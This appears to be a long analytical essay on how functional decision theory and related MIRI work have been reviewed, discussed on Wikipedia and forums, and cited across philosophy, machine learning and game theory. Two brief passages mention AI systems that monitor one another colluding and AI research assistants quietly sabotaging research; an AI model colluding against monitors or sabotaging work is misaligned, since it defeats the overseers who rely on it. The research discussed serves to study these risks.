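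Schwarz distinguished his disagreement with the theory from his reasons for not recommending the paper as it stood, and pointed out that published papers rarely convince him either. He thought a philosophy paper should make a significant point, be clear, place itself correctly in the existing literature and support its claims with coherent arguments. In his judgment, this one met only the first standard.

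Schwarz's main complaint was that Yudkowsky and Soares had not settled what an FDT agent should imagine. A causal decision theorist typically asks what would happen if she took a particular action. In much of the FDT paper, Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to Schwarz to ask the same question and answer it differently. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent can see that the million-dollar box is empty. On this reading, she should take only the empty box because, if she did, it would contain a million dollars. Schwarz objected that, in ordinary English, the right answer is that she would get an empty box.

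Elsewhere in the paper, the agent instead imagines that FDT itself recommends a certain action. Schwarz used blackmail to show the difference. An FDT agent refuses to pay because blackmailers tend to leave known refusers alone. Refusing therefore looks good because of a situation in which nobody has blackmailed the agent and there is nothing to refuse. Schwarz advised Yudkowsky and Soares to use the supposition about FDT's recommendation throughout and drop their claims about what would happen if the agent acted differently.

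But this version requires imagining that a mathematical truth is false, because what FDT recommends in a given case is a mathematical fact. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so an agent who supposed that FDT recommended two-boxing could conclude both that the second box would be empty and that it would contain a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no full account of how to reason from such suppositions. Schwarz thought this gap also undermined their claim that they could easily adapt James Joyce's theorem deriving causal decision theory from conditions on rational preference. The theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities remain coherent under each supposition, and here they probably would not.

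Schwarz also disputed the claim that FDT agents do better. He imagined a man who knows that having children would make him miserable, but who thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist. He values existing, so under FDT he has children and is miserable, while a causal decision theorist has none and lives a better life.

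*Cheating Death in Damascus* presents the same theory and had more success with journals. MIRI released the manuscript in *New paper* (2017), seven months before the FDT preprint. In its *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019), MIRI announced that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted the paper and added that the journal had once come second in a vote on the quality of philosophy journals. Soares co-wrote both papers, but his co-author on this one, Levinstein, was an academic decision theorist.

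The accepted paper was more cautious in places. The 2017 abstract called the counterexamples to causal and evidential decision theory "fatal", and the journal's abstract dropped the word. The journal manuscript credits Spohn, Meacham and Gauthier with related ideas and concedes that FDT has new conceptual problems. Schwarz's standards would favour such changes, but we can't tell from two submissions why one succeeded, because the papers, and probably the referees, were different and Schwarz's is the only account of the rejection. The acceptance does show that academic philosophy was not closed to FDT.

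The two outcomes directly affect citation counts, because a philosopher who wants to mention FDT can now cite a respectable journal paper. If the philosopher does not also cite Yudkowsky and Soares's preprint, its citation count leaves out a reader of the theory. The preprint has not changed since 22 May 2018, when Soares uploaded its second and latest version, so it takes no account of later criticism.

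### How philosophers and Wikipedia editors have treated the theory

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that many people in the rationality community, the readers and writers around LessWrong, took FDT and its variants very seriously, but academic decision theorists did not. He also noted that academics had said little about FDT in public. MacAskill counted himself among the academics, though he said he was "not much of a decision theorist". His remark is an informed impression, and he offered no count to support it.

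MacAskill's best-known objection is a case with two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. Long ago, a predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected the agent to take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying she expected the agent to take the right box, so the bomb is there. According to MacAskill, an agent following FDT should still take the left box, because if the agent's decision procedure produced "left", the simulation would have too, and there would be no bomb.

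An agent disposed to go left would save $100 in almost every such case and almost never encounter a bomb, and in that sense the FDT agent does better. But MacAskill was judging the choice of an agent who knows the bomb is there, and by that measure FDT does terribly. Schwarz had made a similar point about paying a blackmailer one dollar to avoid ruin, though he admitted that neither side could prove its verdict from neutral premises.

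MacAskill also doubted that FDT gives the answer its supporters want in most versions of Newcomb's problem. A predictor might do better than chance by knowing that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. She would not be running anything like the agent's decision procedure, so FDT would apparently treat the link between her prediction and the agent's choice as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. The comparison with two calculators working the same sum is also complicated. If one displays a minus sign wherever the other does not, whether they are running the same algorithm depends on what the sign means to their users. MacAskill concluded that, without an account of its counterfactuals, FDT was "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note".

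Some writers sympathetic to the theory explain the gap by a difference in aims. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, a later post on the EA Forum, describes the debate as stuck and quotes Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Robust Cooperation*. Christiano attributed much of the academics' lack of interest to a disagreement about what decision theory is for. Schwarz partly accepted the distinction, agreeing that an engineer might reasonably ask which decision rule would serve an agent best over its whole life. But he did not think FDT would always win even then, since someone might set out to punish agents that use it. For a world like ours, he would build a causal decision theorist that cares about other people. If Christiano is right, low citation counts in philosophy may partly reflect a lack of interest in the engineering question, which would make them a poor guide to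 how useful machine learning researchers might find the work.

In January 2025, a Wikipedia editor proposed deleting the site's article on FDT, objecting that it relied on preprints and blog posts and that its reliable sources were not about FDT (*Articles for deletion/Functional Decision Theory*, 2025). A second editor looked for independent, reliably published sources with substantial coverage and found only "passing mentions", such as a sentence crediting Levinstein and Soares, alongside Gauthier, Spohn and Poellinger, with theories that recommend taking one box.

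The editor thought the closest thing to a usable source was the philosopher Arif Ahmed's 2021 book *Evidential Decision Theory*. In the passage quoted in the debate, Ahmed mentions FDT as a competitor to evidential decision theory but finds a "lack of clarity surrounding the counterfactuals at the heart of FDT". The editor took this to mean that nobody had yet developed FDT with mathematical rigour, which goes a little further than Ahmed's words. Schwarz and MacAskill had made the same complaint as Ahmed, but it carries extra weight in an academic book by a specialist. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves had acknowledged that the problem was open.

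A third editor found some reputable sources that at least mentioned FDT but was unsure whether several discussed it in depth. Wikipedia deleted the article on 28 January, a week after the nomination. Only three editors had given a view, and they applied Wikipedia's rules on sources, which gave no weight to preprints or to work by the theory's own authors. *Cheating Death in Damascus* therefore could not count towards keeping the article, even though it was peer-reviewed. The editors also cited at most two published works that mention FDT, whereas later that year PhilArchive listed 13 that cite the journal article, so their search was probably not exhaustive. The deletion is better evidence that independent, in-depth treatments were scarce than that philosophers had ignored the theory.

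The second editor reported that an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, then among the article's references, mentioned neither FDT nor Soares. PhilArchive, however, lists that encyclopedia's entry on causal decision theory among the works citing *Cheating Death in Damascus*. The editor did not say which entry it was, so these may be different entries. After the deletion, someone started a new Wikipedia article, *Draft:Functional Decision Theory*. Its references are the arXiv preprint and a *Wired* story about the Zizians, a violent fringe group with roots in the rationality community.

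## Citations to LessWrong and Alignment Forum posts

Wikipedia's editors gave no weight to blog posts, and most citation databases don't count them. This affects the FDT family more than most research, because updateless decision theory began as a LessWrong post. Anyone who wants to know who cites such posts has to use the forum's link counts and read reference lists.

### Where alignment researchers publish

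The most detailed study of where this work appears is *Understanding AI alignment research* by Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), who analysed 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 alignment papers from arXiv. They downloaded the posts in March 2022 and assembled the arXiv papers largely by hand, starting from Riedel and Deibel's bibliography.

Kirchner and colleagues compared the texts by feeding each title and abstract to SPECTER, a language model trained to give similar numbers to papers that cite one another. Forum posts often have no abstract, so they used the first few paragraphs instead. SPECTER turned each text into a list of 768 numbers, and a standard algorithm sorted the texts into five clusters by how close their numbers were. The researchers chose the number of clusters themselves, which they admit was partly subjective, and looked at who had written the most in each cluster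 before naming it.

| Cluster | Items | Most prolific author | Where the work tends to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Stuart Armstrong (154) | Alignment Forum |
| Value alignment | 670 | Stuart Armstrong (54) | Alignment Forum |
| Tool alignment, such as work on language models | 593 | Jacob Steinhardt (20) | arXiv |
| Agent alignment, mostly reinforcement learning | 567 | Sergey Levine (55) | arXiv |
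| AI governance | 383 | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) | Alignment Forum |

The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, 356 more than the number of posts and papers Kirchner and colleagues say they analysed. They do not explain the difference, so the sizes are best treated as approximate.

Decision theory almost certainly falls under alignment foundations, which they define as the search for formal and robust concepts that other alignment research can build on. The cluster also covers many other topics. After Armstrong, its most prolific authors were Scott Garrabrant with 95 items and Abram Demski with 94, both MIRI researchers. The top five authors account for up to 45% of the cluster, or a little less if they co-wrote some items, compared with at most 13% in tool alignment. Because so few people wrote so much of the theory, many of the links between foundations posts are likely to be authors citing themselves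 or close colleagues.

Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. They did not count citations, so their finding does not show how often machine learning papers cite forum posts.

The collection may also understate arXiv's overall share of alignment research. Posts made up three quarters of it, but the number of arXiv papers fell sharply after 2019 while posts kept increasing, so Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had missed recent papers. They trained a classifier to recognise alignment research and ran it on arXiv's artificial intelligence section. It picked out 4,621 papers, more than twice the number of forum posts. The classifier was only moderately accurate, scoring 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so some of those papers probably had little to do with alignment. Even so, arXiv may well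 have held most alignment research in 2022. The contrast between theory and applied work is more reliable than any ratio of posts to papers.

### How posts drop out of the counts

The database that Riedel and Deibel released in 2020 held 358 items of web content, including 161 forum posts: 106 from the Alignment Forum, 38 from LessWrong and 17 from the EA Forum. In reply to a comment, Riedel noted that such posts "don't collect citations on GoogleScholar" and suggested using upvotes and numbers of comments to find the notable ones. Either would measure what forum members think of a post rather than its use outside the forums.

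Riedel's statement has exceptions. A search of Google Scholar once turned up about 48 EA Forum links, apparently because academic papers had cited them. Part of the obstacle is technical. In January 2023 *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* complained that neither forum offered an easy way to cite a post in an academic paper, although MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, did. The writer who runs gwern.net replied that he had got his own essays into Google Scholar by adding hidden labels giving each page's title, author and date. If LessWrong did the same, its posts might start to collect citations from papers, though probably not from one another.

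Literature reviews leave posts out for a different reason. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed AI safety research using mainly peer-reviewed work. They searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, which closed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 after screening them all.

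Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh list the omission of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum as a limitation. They call the forums central to discussion in certain communities and think a comprehensive analysis would cover them. But their search would probably also have missed *Cheating Death in Damascus*, even though it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, because its abstract is about rational choice and not AI.

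Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's map of which terms occurred together is very different from Kirchner's 2022 map. It has groups for human and social concerns, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning and adversarial attacks, none of which resembles alignment foundations, Kirchner's largest cluster. The closest work in the review seems to be under "undesirable behavior", the least common of the eight types of risk they identified. The representative papers there are about whether rational agents will accept correction and what happens when an agent can change its own code. A machine learning researcher who learned about AI safety from this review would have little reason to look for a decision theory post.

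Following citations does not solve the problem. *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020* relied on this method and had no systematic way of picking up forum posts. Readers soon pointed out that it also lacked some research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model. The database had nothing from *Distill*, an online machine learning journal, and was missing two of the papers on a website where Anthropic's interpretability researchers publish. The method's gaps are therefore not specific to decision theory, but they affect it more because so much of that work exists only as posts. The compiler has since begun adding forum posts, using a later version of the dataset that Kirchner and colleagues released.

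### Which posts the forum cites most

LessWrong does record when one post links to another, and calls these links pingbacks. In December 2023 a member of the site's team published *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*, which lists the top 100 posts of 2022. The ranking is by the total karma, or net votes, of the posts that linked to each one, so a link from a popular post counts for more. A few entries give an idea of the list:

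| Rank | Post | Pingbacks | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" | 158 | Why advanced AI is likely to be fatal |
| 2 | "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" | 73 | How to act if survival is unlikely |
| 3 | "A central AI alignment problem" | 96 | Abilities generalising further than good behaviour |
| 4 | "Simulators" | 127 | What kind of thing a language model is |
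| 7 | "A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking" | 48 | How a small network learns arithmetic |
| 15 | "Why Agent Foundations?" | 42 | The case for theoretical research on agents |

Judging by their titles, none of the 100 posts is about decision theory. The closest is "Why Agent Foundations?", which defends the broader kind of research that includes decision theory. Seven posts have "interpretability" in their titles.

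Yudkowsky and Soares, who wrote the FDT preprint, also wrote the top three posts on the list. Yudkowsky wrote the first two and Soares the third, all on other subjects. In 2022 even LessWrong's own members were still linking to them mainly for their views on AI risk, so there is little reason to expect machine learning researchers to have been more interested in their decision theory.

That comparison covers only posts from 2022, so it could not have included Dai's post, which was already 13 years old. A linked spreadsheet ranks posts from all years, and the early decision theory posts may do much better there. The site does not keep a running list of its most cited posts. When a user asked for one in *Is there a place to find the most cited LW articles*, someone replied with a link to the 2023 analysis and guessed that not much had changed.

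Pingback counts are also inflated, because the parts of a series naturally link to one another. Nine of the top 100 posts belong to a single series, "Intro to brain-like-AGI safety".

### Which posts machine learning papers cite

Nobody appears to have counted the forum posts cited in machine learning papers and sorted them by subject. The evidence here is a full count for one paper and individual references from three others, all of which discuss alignment or AI safety broadly. Four papers are far too few to estimate a rate, but they give some idea of why authors cite posts.

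Kirchner and colleagues provide the full count. Their 54 references include eight LessWrong or Alignment Forum posts, and none of the eight is about decision theory, judging by title:

| Subject | Posts cited |
|---|---|
| Overviews of alignment research and advice on doing it | 4 |
| How AI could go wrong, and when advanced AI may arrive | 2 |
| Interviews with AI researchers | 1 |
| The launch of the Alignment Forum | 1 |

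Most of these posts are cited as background reading about the field, as a report or news story might be. The citations are also not outside ones, because two of the paper's authors had funding from the Long-Term Future Fund, part of the effective altruism movement.

More recently, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) cites a 2022 Alignment Forum post on outer misalignment (training a system on the wrong objective) and inner misalignment (ending up with a system that pursues a different objective from the one it was trained on). The reference lists the author as "Alignment Forum", so a search for citations to the person who wrote the post would miss it, even in a database that kept records of posts.

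*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) cites a "shortform", the forums' name for a brief note. It also cites posts from the blogs of Anthropic's alignment team and Redwood Research, a nonprofit, and an essay on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's personal site. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites one of the Anthropic posts, on whether AI systems doing research could quietly sabotage it. Evidently, even a major international report will cite informal publications. Unlike most decision theory posts, that post has experimental results on current models and a well-known laboratory's name.

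The same report cites two arXiv papers on corrigibility, the subject of MIRI's 2015 paper on AI systems that accept correction. One of them, *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, grew out of a series of LessWrong posts that Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, published in 2024. An idea from the forum thus reached a mainstream reference list, but a count of links to LessWrong would miss it because the report cites the arXiv version.

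The way survey writers divide up the field probably also affects which forum posts they cite. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey, organises its subject around robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. The interpretability part is an obvious place to cite a good forum post on that subject. Corrigibility could go under controllability, but Newcomb's problem doesn't fit any of the four categories.

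The best-known interpretability post is probably "interpreting GPT: the logit lens", which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist posted on LessWrong in 2020. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and a final step turns the last layer's output into a score for every possible next word. Nostalgebraist applied that final step to the earlier layers, which roughly shows how the model's prediction takes shape. The method takes a few lines of code and works on many models. Machine learning researchers have since refined it, for example in the "tuned lens", which learns a small correction for each layer.

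The logit lens post very likely has many more citations in machine learning than any post on decision theory, but no published count compares them. Experimenters who use the logit lens need to cite a source for it, and the post is the original one. More people in interpretability than in decision theory also take part in both the forums and academia. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) lists affiliations ranging from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and alignment nonprofits to Harvard, MIT and Tel Aviv University. Such authors are likely to know the forum posts, and they also write for academic readers.

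Comparing only the posts would understate how often decision theory is cited, though. Nostalgebraist never wrote the logit lens up as a paper, so all its citations go to the post. FDT has both a preprint and an article in *The Journal of Philosophy*, so anyone citing it has little need to link to LessWrong. A fair comparison would count citations to every version of each idea.

### The argument over moving to arXiv

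LessWrong users have argued since at least 2022 about whether to put more of their posts on arXiv. Supporters mostly say this would make the work easier to find. A preprint can gain a visible citation count on Google Scholar, and machine learning authors tend to feel safer citing one than a forum post. One former research consultant, who had summarized evidence for governments and companies, recalled almost always leaving out anything that Google Scholar and the publication databases did not index.

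David Manheim, who has adapted several forum posts into papers, gave some figures in August 2022. The most successful paper began as a LessWrong post by Garrabrant about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming at it. Manheim and Garrabrant expanded the post into an arXiv paper, which took them and their helpers roughly another hundred hours. It received 7 citations in its first year and about 50 more after that.

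Another of the papers was closer to MIRI's decision theory. Issa Rice spent less than 20 hours writing a post on the arguments for doing foundational research on agents. Turning it into a paper with Manheim took 89 hours, by Rice's log. When Manheim gave his figures, Google showed no citations to the paper, but it had been out for a year or less. Two papers of different ages can't settle much, but they suggest that arXiv gives a post the chance to be cited and that its subject then makes a large difference. Far more people have a use for Goodhart's law, which matters to anyone who trains a model on an imperfect measure of success, than are interested in arguments about whether to study the foundations of agency.

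ArXiv does not accept everything, either, and has rejected work that was among the most linked on LessWrong in 2022. Neel Nanda submitted the grokking analysis, seventh in the pingback ranking, as a crude PDF of the blog post, and arXiv rejected it. It then rejected a properly typeset version, even though one of its moderators had apparently liked the content. A rewritten paper was accepted at a machine learning conference the following year. ArXiv also rejected the brain-like AGI series, whose author guessed that the casual tone, the layout or the odd mixture of disciplines might have been the reason. One machine learning researcher who favoured posting to arXiv advised against submitting anything that had taken less than about 300 hours of work.

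The most common argument for posting on the forums instead of publishing papers is speed. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research. He said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. People who expect human-level AI very soon see little point in spending that time on formatting. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do their reviews. These are good objections to conferences, but not to arXiv, where a paper can appear without waiting for reviewers.

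According to Transformer, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported more mundane reasons in 2023. Safety researchers outside academia had told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy. He also suggested, admitting the thought was cynical, that keeping research out of academic venues protects it from competition by more skilled people. Others doubted this because anyone can read the Alignment Forum for free. They thought it more likely that writing for academics was tedious and that people exaggerated the burden to get out of it.

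An alignment researcher who works on ideas from neuroscience gave a stronger reply, arguing that for some projects, aiming at machine learning conferences would cut real progress by half or more, partly by changing which questions people chose to work on. The researcher had reached many neuroscientists through blog posts and direct contact, and believed that papers would have reached fewer. Manheim answered that most people on the forum do much less to seek out academics. He also thought that researchers misjudge whether publishing is worth the effort, because they put in all the effort themselves while most of the benefit goes to others. This seems right in general, but how much it matters depends on how many outsiders would use the work, which is in doubt for decision theory.

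Forum comments are at best a partial substitute for peer review. One participant in *Review AI alignment posts*, a discussion of how to review alignment research, thought that commenters on the two forums were not very good at engaging with details and often knew too little machine learning to judge a technical paper. A reader who had moved from academia into mainstream machine learning found research on LessWrong even harder to follow than ordinary papers, and had heard the same from colleagues.

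Decision theory may itself be part of what puts academics off LessWrong. Transformer says the site has historically endorsed unsubstantiated claims, including the idea that "AIs might make decisions based on what other imagined AIs might do", which loosely describes the reasoning behind the FDT family. According to the article, Krueger wrote that claims like this lead some established researchers to conclude that people on LessWrong are confident and ignorant. This is one professor's impression, as retold by a journalist. If it is accurate, some researchers who find a decision theory post will take it as a reason to ignore the site, which is a worse problem than the post being hard to find.

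In 2026 *An alignment journal coming soon* announced plans for a peer-reviewed journal, which may give forum research another route to formal publication. Riedel, who co-compiled the 2020 database, is one of its two managing editors. The journal will pay reviewers and publish their summary of each accepted paper, and the editors eventually hope to publish papers about a month after submission. They want work that needs closer checking than a blog post gets but is unlikely to suit a machine learning conference, and their subjects include the theory of agents.

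When a reader asked whether the journal would take very abstract philosophy, the editors were cautious. They said that seeming even slightly soft could hurt a new technical journal, and that they could only review fields for which they had a good editor. But they invited people to make the case by listing papers that deserved a place. The reader first suggested Yudkowsky's "Timeless Decision Theory", which MIRI had released as a working paper 16 years earlier.

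## Whether machine learning and game theory cite back

Finding authors who could have cited MIRI's decision theory but didn't requires reading the reference lists of papers on the same problem. The clearest shared problem is how programs should act when they can read one another's code. Game theorists studied it first, MIRI's researchers took it up in 2013, and several groups have been running experiments on it with language models since 2025.

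### What MIRI's researchers cite

Barasz and colleagues list 20 references, and use the 12 that are works of game theory to trace the problem's history. In the 1980s Ken Binmore considered games between Turing machines (idealised computers) that exchange their code before playing, but he thought it irrational to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced that result in "Program Equilibrium" (2004). Lance Fortnow (2009), Adam Kalai and colleagues (2010), and Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes (2012) developed the idea further.

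Barasz and colleagues thought that cooperating only with exact copies was too brittle, because two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if their code differs slightly. Their alternative, FairBot, searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. When two FairBots meet, this seems circular, since each one's cooperation depends on the other's. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, resolves the circularity. It says that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code guarantees that if P is provable, then P is true, so a proof of P exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate.

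That argument assumes unlimited time to search for proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that it still works for programs that check proofs only up to a certain length, as long as the limit is high enough. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists the question, and without a hint, all of them got the answer wrong at first. Of the paper's 18 references, six are game theory, counting three works by Thomas Schelling on strategy and deterrence, and three come from MIRI. Critch cites Tennenholtz, Fortnow, and Peters and Szentes, but not Kalai and colleagues.

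Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT preprint, by contrast, cites 47 works, mostly philosophy. The only one from game theory is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's founding book of 1944. The preprint does not cite Tennenholtz, although its twin prisoner's dilemma is close to his case of a program meeting its copy. Nor does it cite *Robust Cooperation*, which Yudkowsky had co-written three years earlier. Authors evidently leave out related work they know well, so a missing citation is weak evidence that they had not heard of a paper or thought little of it.

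| Paper | References | Game theory | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barasz and colleagues | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Critch | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 47 | 1 | 0 |

The three reference lists have 85 entries in total. A few are about AI, such as Judea Pearl's work on causation, but none is a machine learning paper, so it is slightly misleading to ask whether machine learning "cites back." Of the two fields, these MIRI papers cite only game theory, so it is the only one where citations in both directions can be measured.

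### Four recent papers on players that can read each other

The outside sample is four papers from 2025 and 2026, found by searching for work on language models playing games with visible source code and on the theory behind such games. The sample is very small and not random.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether language models could understand strategies written as code. The models read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time after the researchers had removed comments and revealing names. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had models write programs to play for them, read the opponent's last program, and revise their own. Their 43 references include *Robust Cooperation*, cited for strategies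 that cooperate only if they can prove the opponent will too, and a 2022 paper by Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell on surprises in open-source game theory. They cite neither the FDT preprint nor any forum post. NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, accepted the paper, but some of its funding came from the Cooperative AI Foundation, so it may not count as an outside citation in the strictest sense.

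A second team, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), was working on much the same idea at the time. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* aims to let learning agents respond directly to each other's strategies. Agents can't usefully read each other's strategies when these are stored as a neural network's numbers, so the team had a language model write each strategy as code and repeatedly improve it against the opponent's code. The agents quickly found the best outcome in three simple coordination games but were unstable in a harder foraging task. The paper explains FairBot and Löb's theorem in some detail because the team sees its method as a looser, practical version of program equilibrium. It cites both the preprint and the workshop version of *Robust Cooperation*, along with Critch's 2016 preprint and the 2022 paper.

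Lin and colleagues acknowledge that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner published first, but they probably did not just copy the earlier paper's reference list, since it lacks two of the MIRI papers they cite.

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) has strategies written in ordinary prose instead of code. One player sees the other's strategy, then either shares a sum of money or keeps all of it. A language model reads both strategies and works out which choice the first player's strategy requires. In a tournament of nine strategies, the ones that did best shared only under certain conditions, such as when the other player would share with them. Glass cites *Robust Cooperation*, the FDT preprint, a LessWrong post by Benja Fallenstein about a 2013 tournament between programs that could read each other's code, and the software for a 2014 tournament. According to Glass, the top three programs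 in 2013 ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

The most recent paper is also the closest to MIRI's own mathematics. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), a FairBot with a limit on the length of its proofs. Critch, Dennis and Russell had left open what happens when it meets CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit, and checked the result with the proof assistant Lean. They also found that programs cooperated more when they had more information about each other. This may be bad for AI safety, because systems meant to monitor one another might collude.

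Duclaux and colleagues cite *Robust Cooperation*, the 2019 journal version of Critch's theorem, and the 2022 paper. They also cite a LessWrong post by Alex Mennen with the results of what appears to be the same 2013 tournament that Glass describes, and they copied some of the tournament's programs for their own experiments. Two of the four papers thus cite LessWrong posts, both for a tournament rather than for a theory of rational choice.

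### Counting only the citations that were possible

A fair comparison counts only cases where a citation was possible and appropriate. A paper and a work it might cite form an eligible pair if the work was public first and both deal with the same problem. The citing rate is the share of eligible pairs in which the paper cites the work. The asymmetry is the MIRI side's citing rate divided by the outside rate. A value of 1 means that the two sides cite each other at the same rate, and a higher value means that MIRI's researchers cite outside work at a higher rate than others cite theirs.

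The problem here is how programs or written strategies should act when they can read one another. On the MIRI side, the works to cite are *Robust Cooperation* and Critch's theorem, in either version. On the game theory side they are the four works published between 2004 and 2012 by Tennenholtz, Fortnow, Kalai and colleagues, and Peters and Szentes. The FDT preprint is not in the count because it is about rational choice in general. The reference lists give the following pattern:

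| Citing paper | Tennenholtz | Fortnow | Kalai | Peters and Szentes | *Robust Cooperation* | Critch's theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barasz and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – |
| Critch | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Internal | – |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Glass | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
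| Duclaux and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The two MIRI papers cite the four game theory works in seven of eight eligible pairs, a rate of 87.5%. The four recent papers cite the two MIRI works in six of eight eligible pairs, a rate of 75%. The asymmetry is 87.5 divided by 75, or about 1.2. With so few pairs, one more citation by Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner or by Glass would have made the two rates equal.

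In the same table, the four recent papers cite the four older game theory works in 7 of 16 possible cases, or 44%, well below their rate for the MIRI papers. All four cite both Tennenholtz and *Robust Cooperation*, a preprint that came out of a MIRI workshop, while Fortnow, Kalai, and Peters and Szentes get one citation each. Kalai's paper appeared in a leading game theory journal and Peters and Szentes's in *Econometrica*, a top economics journal. *Robust Cooperation* has become a more standard reference on this problem than either, at least in these four papers.

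The MIRI side's rate is too high because all four game theory works were chosen from Barasz and colleagues' own reference list, which guaranteed that paper a perfect score. Critch's list is a slightly better test, and it includes three of the four, the same as the outside rate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also name Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 book *Modeling Bounded Rationality* as one of the first formal treatments of these games. Neither MIRI paper cites it, and adding it would lower the MIRI side's rate to 7 out of 10.

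Publication dates matter more than any of these choices. Barasz and colleagues' *Robust Cooperation* cites Tennenholtz's 2004 paper, but it came out ten years later, so Tennenholtz could not have cited it. Comparing the two reference lists without the dates would show only that MIRI cites game theory without being cited back. Tennenholtz's paper also came out years before the earliest works in the FDT family, Dai's 2009 post and Yudkowsky's 2010 working paper. The other three game theory works came out before 2014, so they could not have cited *Robust Cooperation* or Critch's theorem either.

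Ignoring this would turn a nearly even exchange into an apparently one-sided one. Tennenholtz alone would add two failures to cite, and the four game theory works together would add eight:

| Pairs counted | MIRI side's rate | Outside rate | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible pairs only | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1.2 |
| Without Barasz and colleagues' reference list | 3 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 1.0 |
| With Rubinstein's book added | 7 of 10 | 6 of 8 | 0.9 |
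| Ignoring dates for Tennenholtz | 7 of 8 | 6 of 10 | 1.5 |
| Ignoring dates for all four game theory works | 7 of 8 | 6 of 16 | 2.3 |

### How the choice of papers affects the result

The search probably favoured MIRI. According to Duclaux and colleagues, Critch, Dennis and Russell named open-source game theory. Researchers who use the phrase have therefore often read at least one of Critch's papers, and a search for games with visible source code is likely to find these researchers' work.

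Authors who come to the problem from other literature use different terms and start from different papers. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) introduces the problem with work by Kalai and colleagues, in which players commit in advance to actions that depend on each other's commitments. If each player commits to cooperating on condition that the other does, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma becomes stable. *Conditional Recall* (2025) reviews commitment devices through Schelling, Kalai and Tennenholtz, and objects that people may be unable to inspect code fully or may alter it afterwards. Neither passage mentions work from MIRI. These papers are not in the count, because a single passage doesn't show everything a paper cites. If neither paper cited either MIRI work, the outside rate would fall from 75% to 50% and the asymmetry would rise to 1.75.

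The definition of "the same problem" matters even more. Multi-agent learning has its own large literature on cooperation, and two of its best-known papers appeared in 2017. In one, Joel Leibo and colleagues trained agents on "sequential social dilemmas", versions of the prisoner's dilemma that play out over many steps in a simulated world. The other was Foerster's paper on agents that take each other's learning into account. Both came out before the FDT preprint, so their original versions couldn't have cited it. They could have cited *Robust Cooperation*, but their agents learn from experience and don't search for proofs about each other's code, so the citation would have been mostly a courtesy.

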